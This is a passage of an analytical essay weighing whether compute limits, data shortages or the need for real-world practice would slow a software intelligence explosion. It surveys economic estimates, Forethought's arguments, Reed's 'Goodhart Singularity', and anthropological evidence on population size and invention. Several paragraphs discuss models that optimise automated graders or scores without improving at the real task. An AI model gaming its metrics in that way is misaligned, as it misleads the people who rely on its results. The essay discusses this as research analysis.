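The evidence for r is weak. In two of the three fields the 90% interval extends below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing rapidly. If some software improvements worked only because researchers had more chips to test and use them on, part of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates came from the chips. Chan and colleagues accept that r would then be lower in a software intelligence explosion, where the number of chips stays fixed.

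### What AI companies buy

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for compute. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, the two inputs probably substitute for each other easily. They therefore estimated the elasticity of substitution as the percentage rise in compute per employee that went with a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute.

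When Whitfill and Wu measured compute as the amount of calculation, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. This would allow a software intelligence explosion if r is also above 1. But larger AI models may need larger experiments, so they also measured compute as the number of experiments a company could afford at close to the size of its largest model. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

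The results differ because models grew faster than chips became cheaper. The price of a given amount of computation fell, but the price of an experiment with a model as large as the latest one rose faster than wages.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis on parts of the data and with other ways of measuring prices:

| Version of the analysis | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
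|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. That is true of the right-hand column, but the 0.89 on the left is below the threshold of 1, and below that threshold compute does set a ceiling. It is also close enough to 1 that we can't tell from the data which side is correct.

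The estimates for experiments have a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took it to be a third of training compute in every company and every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of experiments constant. Once they control for training compute, prices can explain only the number of employees. They admit this estimate could be "badly wrong".

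Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. An error in the ratio would not change the elasticities as long as the true ratio stayed constant, but there is no good evidence that it did.

### A brake that may still allow a large speed-up

The consequences for r depend on which elasticity estimate is right. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can eventually substitute for compute and the condition is unchanged. If it is below 1, AI research reaches a limit unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

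In the intermediate case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but only labour's share of the research effort benefits from the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, we divide r by three, and the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63, well below the threshold. Extra AI researchers would still help, but the acceleration would not sustain itself.

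A ceiling may also be very high. Forethought calculates that, with an elasticity of 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make AI software improve about 30 times faster, so a year's progress would take 12 days. The view that compute will prevent an intelligence explosion therefore depends on a fairly low elasticity, or on some other reason to think the ceiling is near. If raw compute is the right measure, the history of AI offers little support for this view, because compute per researcher has changed enormously without stopping progress.

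Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* gives another reason to doubt that limited computation will slow progress: better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can support more research each year. But this helps only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size. If a new algorithm makes every experiment twice as efficient, it also makes the largest model twice as powerful, and the company can still run only as many experiments at that level as before.

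So the dispute is largely about whether small experiments are good enough. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and check. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that AI might get better at this.

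Algorithms may also need large computers to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has made training about 2.5 times more efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. They illustrate an extreme version with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If compute stays at 10, raising algorithmic quality from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100, but raising it further adds nothing until compute grows. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on the chips they had.

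### The time each round takes

Training takes time even with plenty of chips, and Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that most models of the feedback loop neglect this. In the usual equations, an r above 1 leads to infinite capability on a definite date, though nobody expects that to happen literally. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to finish building a better system before the new one can start work.

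Suppose AI researchers keep doubling the speed of computers, and each doubling lets them do the next one in half the time. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if every doubling takes at least three months, no more than four can fit into any year. Ord proves that if each round of improvement has a minimum length, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvement per round.

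This weakens the most extreme predictions more than it weakens the idea of an explosion. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each round brings a larger percentage improvement than the last, and Ord thinks this is the default for such feedback loops. But the 17-month calculation requires software quality to double in about two weeks by the ninth doubling, while Chan and colleagues say training runs can take three months or more. AI systems would have to get several doublings out of each run, shorten the runs, or keep improving a model after its main training. Chan and colleagues think all this may be possible but do not know how far it can go.

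Ord also points out that many of these models describe efficiency rather than intelligence. They predict a growing number of researchers of the same ability. If cleverer researchers can do things that no number of ordinary ones could, the models may underestimate the effect of better AI.

### How close the feedback is in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues compared the feedback with what AI companies have reported. They measured AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. They calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive.

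The threshold comes from past trends. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort, including compute, have each roughly tripled every year, so the calculation assumes that they grow at the same percentage rate. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% for one efficiency gain to lead to another of the same size.

The best evidence Cunningham and colleagues found implies a gain of about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would compound to more than ninefold. Cunningham and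 colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overrate how much AI helps them.

This average suggests that the feedback was not yet strong enough, but AI's usefulness was rising quickly over the period it covers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues conclude that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" the threshold. If those gains reach it, compute for experiments will matter more, because researchers will no longer be the scarce input.

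### The missing figures for data

Cunningham and colleagues include data in two of their models, but not in the calculation behind the 15% threshold. They also note that there are hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software, and counts better data as software. If much of the software half came from new text or from examples that experts wrote, running more AI researchers on the same chips would not necessarily repeat that progress.

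Better figures could settle part of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare what they achieve. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. To separate the effects of data and algorithms, a company could train an old algorithm and a new one on the same data, then repeat the comparison with newer data. Small models are cheap enough for many researchers to try this, but only a few companies have the chips to check whether the result holds for the largest ones.

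## The view that AI must practise in the world, and the reply to it

Tom Reed, formerly of the AI policy research institute GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that even if AI systems learn to improve AI software by themselves, we should expect them to become brilliant at AI research but stay poor at most other work. He doubts that AI systems in an isolated data centre could work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease, design mosquito-sized killer drones or manage a Fortune 500 company, however good they were at AI research. He expects superhuman AI in such fields eventually, but only after companies have put AI to work in them.

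### Reed's argument

Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. If an AI model had one general intelligence that grew with training, its skills should improve together, but models are very uneven. For example, they outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam before they came close to practising law. He thinks models are good at whatever their developers gave them a chance to practise. Much of that practice happens in reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically scored tasks. According to Mechanize, a company that makes these environments, an engineer spends about a week on each one to fix a single failure of a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign that skills do not transfer far between tasks.

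For most jobs, AI companies also lack anything to practise on. The internet has plenty of advice about raising money for a company or negotiating with a militia, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing either. Code is an exception, because a program is itself text. In most other fields, Reed says, training on text is like training the program AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of letting it play against itself, which is how it mastered chess and Go. His example is the card game Dominion. Anthropic's model Claude writes persuasive strategy advice for it but does not play very well, because its training rewarded advice that looks good, whether or not it wins games.

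People who think computation sets the pace would answer that better algorithms need less data to reach a given level of skill, a property called sample efficiency. Reed replies that for most tasks the relevant data does not exist, and that a learner that needs only a thousandth as much data still needs some. He also doubts that sample efficiency has improved much, and cites analysts who attribute most of the recent gains to better data rather than better algorithms.

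Developers could try to simulate the missing practice, but they would need a way to score it, and whoever designs the score must already know what success looks like. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed's example is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. The people who maintain that software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Software is one of the easiest fields to check, so we should expect a bigger gap elsewhere. An AI company could write a test of how well a model would do as a presidential candidate and train the model to pass it. Without voters, the company could not tell whether the model had become a better candidate or just better at the test. Reed calls the result a "Goodhart Singularity", in which an isolated AI seems to approach superintelligence because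 its scores keep rising.

His other objection to simulation comes from economics, and he admits that it is more speculative. Friedrich Hayek argued that knowledge of what people want and can do is scattered among millions of them, and that much of it is revealed only by what they buy and sell. Ludwig von Mises had earlier made a similar argument against central planning. For AI, this implies that some practice data can't be simulated because it doesn't exist yet. Nobody, including the customers, knows how many people will buy a new product at a given price until it is on sale. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, but it is usually useless within minutes because the other players don't do what he expected.

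An AI might not need to know all this in advance if it could learn on the job, as people do. Human or AI researchers in a data centre could try to design a method for this continual learning. Reed asks how they would tell a good method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on, like the set evolution had when it shaped human learning.

Reed's claim that the data does not exist covers three situations. A company's sales calls and internal emails exist but are private, so an AI developer could buy them. A skilled mechanic's movements leave no record, but a camera could capture them. Only the market's reaction to a new product cannot be collected until the product is on sale. Human firms also have to launch a product to find out whether it sells. An AI that had studied every past launch would still have to test its ideas, but it might need fewer tests than a human firm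 does. Hayek's point therefore shows that some contact with the world is necessary, but not how much. Reed considers that AI companies may build factories and pay workers to wear cameras, but he thinks this would be so slow and expensive that it would still determine the pace of progress.

### Learning from experience

A year before Reed's essay, two leading reinforcement learning researchers made a much more hopeful forecast from a related premise. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, argue that AI is unlikely to become superhuman in many important fields by imitating people. They also argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. But they expect AI agents to generate far more data by acting in the world than people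 have ever written down.

Silver and Sutton's main proposal is to train models with grounded rewards, which measure what happens when someone acts on a model's answer. Developers often reward a model when an expert approves of its answer, before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and they think it limits performance because the model can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it is prejudging the cake, while someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty provides a grounded reward. Similarly, an AI tutor could learn from its students' exam results, and a health assistant from its user's sleep and resting heart rate. Silver and Sutton also want agents to keep learning for months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation.

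"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that an agent without contact with reality will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". An AI trained 300 years ago on human reasoning might have treated every physical problem in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond earlier ways of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds when the results proved them wrong.

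Experience in Silver and Sutton's sense need not come from the physical world or the economy. AlphaProof, the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. Outside mathematics, however, their own history of the field partly supports Reed. Programs mastered Go and chess by playing against themselves, and learned many video games by trial and error. But these agents did not progress from simulations with one exact reward to open-ended problems, and most researchers turned to human data instead.

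Silver and Sutton expect no shortage of grounded rewards, because the world is full of measurable quantities such as profit, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. But *Echo* (2026) describes agents already at work for users that gather vast amounts of experience and have no automatic way to tell whether an action achieved its real purpose. A signal can also be too slow or too crude. An agent that learned from global carbon dioxide levels would wait years for each result and could hardly separate its own effect from everyone else's. Silver and Sutton propose letting users report how satisfied they are and using those reports to adjust which signals count, so that a little human judgement guides a lot of independent learning.

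*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) partly addresses the problem of missing rewards. Its agents learn from human examples and also try their own actions, learning from the results without a score. This can teach an agent what its actions do, but it still needs another source to learn which results are worth having. Silver and Sutton similarly want an agent to build a model of how the world responds and plan with it. An agent with a better model needs fewer real trials, so their programme requires less real-world practice than Reed's argument does.

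### Forethought's reply

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is the most detailed reply to arguments like Reed's. It accepts that a lack of data will slow AI down, but argues that a software intelligence explosion would still accelerate and that AI would then learn most jobs quickly.

The essay distinguishes three things that a developer may be short of:

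- Quantity means more examples of a kind the developer already has, such as more Wikipedia articles.
- Quality means better examples of the same skills, such as expert solutions to hard mathematics problems.
- Coverage means examples of skills missing from the data, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

It also divides future progress into three phases. The first is a scaling phase, which lasts until AI matches people at AI research. The second is a software intelligence explosion inside data centres. The third is a period of broad deployment in which AI learns thousands of specific jobs. The table summarises its view of each phase.

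| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Already reduces the gains from more training | Already reduces the gains from more training | Could cause long delays if skills don't transfer between tasks |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not significant | Harder to improve above human level | New techniques lack human writing about them |
| Broad deployment | Small, if AI learns from as little data as people do | Small, since people also learn from messy data | Missing at first, but quick to gather in competitive industries |

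Forethought's largest concession is in the top row, where it agrees that reinforcement learning on one kind of task still improves performance on other kinds fairly little. If that continues, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of AI research, including hard-to-define skills such as knowing which experiments are worth running. Reed could accept nearly all of this. The concession means that a lack of data could delay the start of an intelligence explosion, even if Forethought is right about everything that happens after that.

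The delay could be long, because building environments requires expert labour. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds them for several leading AI companies. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he says his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and only so many top people are available. He warns that developers who try to scale up too quickly will "just produce slop".

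Forethought expects less trouble during the explosion itself. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate past improvements in software, which let developers reach the same skill with less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment. Most importantly, AI research is the AI companies' own work, so they can see where their systems fail at it and design new practice tasks. Reed makes a similar exception for coding and for some legal and marketing work, because AI companies are their own customers there and so already have the contact with real work that he considers necessary.

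### The human-quality ceiling and the paradigm tax

Data quality becomes a problem when AI surpasses the people it has learned from. So far, developers have improved quality mostly by extracting what people already know. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. To pass this ceiling, AI systems must produce better examples than any they have seen. They might do this by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training a new model to give the improved answer straight away.

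Forethought thinks this will work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An expert can already set a task that no person could solve, check the AI's solution and use it for training. But above the ceiling, every improvement in data quality takes more thinking and compute. Forethought admits that earlier forecasts, including its own, may have been too aggressive for this reason, because they counted better data as software progress. It adds that quality is already close to the ceiling in many fields. If progress in those fields has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

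The "paradigm tax" comes from a lack of training data on new techniques. Today's models know a great deal about the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. When an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. The AI could add its own paper to the next model's training data, but models with poor sample efficiency learn little from one paper. They might use inherited techniques as well as people do but be worse than people at using their own inventions. AI systems could write thousands of worked examples of the new technique, but that takes compute, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human writing.

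The tax matters most at the start of an explosion. Forethought places that start at AI-human parity, when an AI company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Together, the AI systems and researchers might supply ten times the research labour of the researchers alone. If labour accounts for about half of progress and compute for the rest, software would then improve about three times faster, since the square root of 10 is 3.2. But AI could reach parity while still learning new things much less efficiently than people, because its speed and numbers would make up for it.

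One reader of the essay objected that AI may need human-level sample efficiency before an explosion can happen, because researchers have to keep updating their sense of which ideas are promising as the field moves. Forethought replies that people would keep doing the parts of research for which little data exists. It adds that without people, AI systems could manage by checking constantly and thinking for a very long time, which would slow them down but not stop them. This is plausible for coding mistakes, which show up quickly, but less convincing for a badly chosen research direction, which may look reasonable for months.

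### Why progress could be slower and still accelerate

Suppose that with enough data, AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If poor data makes each step take 50% longer, the steps take six months and six weeks. The second step is still four times as fast as the first, so progress is slower but accelerates just as much. Forethought argues that data problems slow every step in this way, because no step above human level can draw on better human data and each new paradigm arrives with no human writing about it. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

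The argument depends on the handicap staying the same. It might grow instead, for example if AI-written data became harder to check as it moved further beyond what people can judge. Forethought's example assumes a very rapid explosion, so the handicap would have to quadruple from one step to the next to cancel the acceleration, which sounds unlikely. On the average estimates from Chan and colleagues in the previous section, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before, so a handicap that grew by about a third with each doubling would cancel the acceleration (0.76 × 1.32 ≈ 1).

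Extrapolating from the past trend could also underestimate future progress. If data quality gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, that difficulty is already part of the trend. Once AI passed the ceiling, the difficulty would stop growing and progress would accelerate beyond the trend. Forethought considers this less likely because it sees a fairly sharp difference between extracting knowledge that people have and creating knowledge from scratch.

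### Do learning methods transfer?

Forethought's reply to Reed depends mainly on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Engineers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, yet we can use it to learn string theory. Forethought therefore expects an efficient learning algorithm developed in a data centre to work in offices and factories too. The algorithm might be a new way to train networks, a model that learns from its inputs and reasoning during a task, a better use of synthetic data (training data generated by an AI), or something new.

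If this is right, Reed's evidence about uneven skills matters less than he thinks. It shows that today's networks stay close to their training, but it is weak evidence about how fast a better algorithm could learn a new job.

Forethought's examples are rather favourable to its case, though. AlphaZero moved between games with complete rules and a clear winner, and large collections of images already existed when the Transformer moved to images. Neither had to learn from a few months of ambiguous results, as a new sales manager does. The human brain is the best example, but evolution tested it in the real world. Early humans had to persuade, bargain with and lead each other, so selling and managing may be closer to what our brains evolved for than mathematics is. An algorithm tuned on code and mathematics would have to transfer the other way, to selling and managing.

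Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of transfer with DiscoRL, a system that discovers learning algorithms. Many agents play games while a shared network determines how each one learns from its results, and training adjusts that network so that the agents learn better. A learning rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked on two other collections of games that were not used to discover it. The rule transferred, as Forethought would expect, but Oh and colleagues also found that more numerous and more varied games produced better rules, which fits Reed's point about needing diverse problems. All these games also keep score, which most jobs do not.

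A data centre may be able to generate some of that variety. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) replaced human-designed games with randomly generated networks. One network determined how a game responded to each action, and others determined the rewards. Gaspard trained a learning rule on 16 of these games and then tested it on new agents. The rule did better after training than before on all 26 test games, including six designed by people, such as Space Invaders, but on those six it did worse than DQN, a standard learning algorithm from 2015. Gaspard made only one training run, with about 1/150 of the experience used for the 57-game version of DiscoRL, so we can't tell whether the rule fell short of DQN because the generated games were too alike or because the training was too short.

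Trained networks may also transfer better than Reed supposed in May. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained an open-weight model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts. The model improved on all six outside tests. On one that asks for complete software systems and allows up to ten hours for some of them, it solved five of 20 tasks, up from one, although it had never practised tasks that long. On another test, its typical failed attempt before this training had passed 86% of the target checks. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned to finish its work properly, for instance by testing everything the instructions asked for. They also cite earlier work in which practice at office tasks raised a model's score on a coding test from 20.5% to 26.3%.

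A habit of checking one's work would be useful in almost any job, so this is evidence against the idea that AI must learn each skill separately. But the researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks, and all the outside tests involve work that a program can grade.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when no program can grade a model's answers. They trained small models with PPO, an algorithm that researchers first tried on simulated robots and video games. One model practised mathematics, and a program checked its answers. Another practised ordinary chat requests, and its reward came from a separate model trained on a large set of human preferences.

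| Training | Mathematics test | Open-ended conversation test |
|---|---|---|
| None of this practice | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, with an automatic check | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Chat, with a reward based on human preferences | 79.2% | 61.2% |

The same algorithm worked in both fields, and practice at mathematics helped with conversation. But the model that had practised mathematics did about half as well at conversation as the other model. Yin and colleagues found the same limit in a model that had practised on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers. People still had to supply much of the knowledge of what makes a good answer. Selling and managing are probably more like conversation than mathematics in this respect, and it takes longer to find out whether they have been done well. An AI model also scored the conversation test, so even the 61.2% is open to Reed's objection about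 measures that become targets.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) offers evidence about learning on the job. It compared AI agents with college students in games whose rules the players had to discover. The best human player did better in two games, and an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 did better in two others. In one game the agent won, successful agents wrote programs to infer the hidden rules and checked their predictions, while some students reduced or stopped their testing. The students varied their actions more from one attempt to the next. These results don't fit Reed's picture of AI as helpless outside its training, though trying again is far easier in a game than in a business.

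### Checking against real work

Forethought allows for AI researchers having some contact with the world. It suggests that they develop a learning method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as specialist accounting software, the video game World of Warcraft and government computer systems. They would then try it on a few real jobs and keep improving whatever transferred best. Evolution never selected for transfer in this deliberate way.

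This is a good answer to Reed's claim that an isolated data centre couldn't judge a learning method, but it means the data centre is no longer isolated. The pace of research then depends on how many real jobs the researchers need and how long each one takes. If it takes six months to tell whether decisions in a management job were good, researchers can complete only two rounds of testing a year, however fast their computers are. They can test many methods at once in each round, but they have to wait for a round to finish before using its results to design the next. Forethought's plan is therefore fast only if success on digital tasks predicts success in real jobs well enough that the slow tests rarely change the researchers' conclusions.

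AI would then have to learn the jobs themselves. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC did this, the first attempt would fail and developers would need time to learn how to use the data. He expects small delays like these to add up to several years.

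Recordings are also limited, as Silver and Sutton's argument makes clear, because they show what people did and what followed but not what would have happened if people had done something else. That may be enough for an AI to take over an existing job, but it is less help for doing the job in a new way, because the AI has to test whether the new way works. Forethought's claim that AI will learn most work quickly is therefore stronger for routine work than for invention.

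Companies might also refuse to share their records, since an AI that learned from them could end up working for competitors. Forethought illustrates the problem with three firms in a sandwich industry that each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm takes $4 of that because it now controls something scarce. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, down from $2. Even when all three sell, at least one of them gets $3 or less and would do better by holding out, so a deal that could benefit everyone might still collapse.

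Forethought is unsure how realistic this is, and thinks exclusive contracts would usually solve the problem. An AI company could train a model on one firm's records and let only that firm use it. Competitors would then find it hard to hold out. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI could learn most work within a year of the explosion. But exclusive contracts would keep each firm's experience separate, so AI would learn more slowly than if it could combine the records of a whole industry. Reed, by contrast, concludes that organisations with records of real work have more power than they realise. He mentions Ukraine, which is already using its position.

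### Evidence that would separate the two views

The most direct test would be to rank several learning methods, developed only on code and mathematics, by how quickly they learn unfamiliar digital tasks. Researchers would then give each method the same few weeks of experience in real work, such as selling a product, running a small team or planning laboratory experiments, and rank them again. If the ranking stayed much the same, AI researchers could choose good methods without leaving the data centre, as Forethought expects. If it changed a lot, their digital tests would be measuring the wrong thing, as Reed predicts. Whoever judges the real work should not have designed the digital tests, and at least some of the results should come from customers or instruments instead of a grader's opinion.

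Researchers could also compare a method developed on many different digital tasks with one developed on only a few, using the same amount of compute for each. Gaspard proposes a small version of this comparison, in which one learning rule gets the same set of invented games repeatedly while another always gets new ones. If the gains from variety levelled off with digital tasks alone, and adding real-world tasks then brought a large improvement, that would support Reed's view.

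AI companies' spending on data, which according to Transformer now includes billions of dollars a year paid to outside suppliers, is easier evidence to gather. If AI begins to learn new jobs from as little experience as people need, the companies should be able to enter a new field with far fewer expert-written tasks than they bought for coding. If every new field costs as much as the last, skills are still not transferring well. Total spending could rise in either case, because companies may enter more fields at once, so the cost of reaching a given level of skill in each new field would be a more useful measure.

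## Do larger and better-connected populations invent more?

If invention comes from populations, large, well-connected societies should have had more and better technology than small, isolated ones. Anthropologists have tested this with old tools and population counts, and psychologists with groups of students.

Most of these tests can't show whether data or computation limits invention, because extra people notice and try more things but also add computation with their brains. Larger populations should invent more in either case. To tell the two explanations apart, we need studies that keep the number of people fixed and change only who learns from whom.

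### Tasmania

Henrich built his 2004 model to explain a decline in Tasmanian technology after rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Vaesen reports that Henrich estimated the population fell from 5,000 people to 2,000.

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) argues that there may have been little technological decline in Tasmania to explain. Bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, about 4,000 years ago and at least 6,000 years after the separation from mainland Australia. Making one took little skill, only breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which were harder to make. Henrich's model predicts that a shrinking population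 loses its hardest skills first, so the loss of an easy one counts against his explanation.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that little in the theory depends on Tasmania, which they leave for a separate paper. But they point out that a simple tool may belong to a larger set of techniques. Arrows, for example, are useless to someone who can no longer make bowstrings. Bone points might have belonged to a harder craft, such as making warm clothes, but that needs separate evidence.

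Henrich and colleagues describe a more direct test of the model, a study by Bell (2015) of women in Tonga learning a new weaving technique. The women's results followed the lopsided Gumbel curve that Henrich had assumed, and Bell's estimates of α and β implied that the skill could well decay if the teachers weren't good enough. Tongans had in fact lost this technique after European contact, and began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum.

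### Counting tools

Islands suit this research because the sea limits contact, which makes it clearer who belongs to which population. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Kline and Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the tools and their parts. The science writer Matt Ridley explains in a newspaper column that a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16.

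Larger populations had more tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool. Between these two extremes, a tenfold rise in population goes with roughly twice as many kinds.

Collard and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found a similar pattern in 40 small food-producing societies. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of tool parts. It remained the only significant factor when they took the risk of food shortages into account.

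*Tool use as adaptation* summarises a study with a different result, in which Collard and others compared North American hunter-gatherer groups from the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries. The risk of food shortages predicted their tools better than population did, presumably because people whose food supply is unreliable need more specialised equipment.

Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population alongside at least one other possible cause. Two supported the population theory and six did not, and in four of those six only the risk of food shortages mattered. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a similar judgement from Collard and his co-authors, that more than two-thirds of the tests fail to support the theory.

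### Who belongs to the population?

Henrich and colleagues object that several of the six negative studies use much the same data, and that one contains no empirical test. More importantly, they argue that these studies counted the wrong people. The N in Henrich's formula is the number of people who share knowledge, which may be much larger than a single community. One dataset treated nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried, raided together and held yearly rituals. Many Californian groups in the data traded with each other using shell money. Henrich and colleagues compare this to counting the different kinds of tools in each US city, where we wouldn't expect small cities to have fewer kinds because they can get tools from elsewhere.

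The population figures may also be wrong. Henrich and colleagues checked the figures for 15 Californian groups against an older review of census evidence and found a match for only one. For the North Foothills Yokuts, one source gives 360 people and the other 3,900. Errors of this size could easily hide a real relationship.

These objections weaken the negative studies but do not support the theory. If we can't say how many people a hunter-gatherer group learned from, we can't use that group to test the theory in either direction. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, accept that contact is hard to measure. They cite an estimate that hunter-gatherers interact with more than 300 adults of their own sex in a lifetime, compared with about 20 for male chimpanzees. They add that a population's history matters, because a growing population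 may still have fewer tools than a smaller, shrinking one.

Derex and Mesoudi also argue that population size only limits how complex a toolkit can become, while risk and other needs determine how close people get to that limit. This could explain why population often doesn't predict the number of tools. But if there is a limit, small isolated groups should never have very complex technology. In *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, a reply to Henrich about Tasmania, the anthropologist Dwight Read argues that such models contradict the data on hunter-gatherers. Polar Inuit, for instance, had complex implements although only a few hundred people were in contact with each other. The limit must be higher than the theory suggests, unless they owed these implements to earlier contact with other groups.

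The two camps also disagree about how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues cite research showing that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents. If they learned only from their parents, group size would make no difference. Henrich and colleagues answer that people start with their parents and later copy someone better, if they meet one. The Aka of central Africa say they learned most skills from a parent, but young men learn to hunt elephants from famous hunters. The Aka have also recently taken up the crossbow, which the first users could not have learned from their parents. I find this answer fairly convincing, because the model needs only some copying of successful people.

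Evidence that population growth caused inventions in prehistory is weaker. Powell, Shennan and Thomas argued in 2009 that new tools, ornaments and art appeared in the late Stone Age once people lived close enough together. Vaesen and colleagues cite newer genetic estimates suggesting that they appeared in Europe when its population was unusually low, and in Africa while populations were shrinking. Because new genetic data can reverse the result, the population estimates are too uncertain to test the theory.

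### Continents, cities and researchers

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer assumed that everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, which others can then use. Twice as many people should therefore have twice as many ideas. For most of history, better technology allowed the land to feed more people, so a larger population should also have grown faster. Kremer found that the growth rate of the world's population did rise roughly in line with its size until the 1960s.

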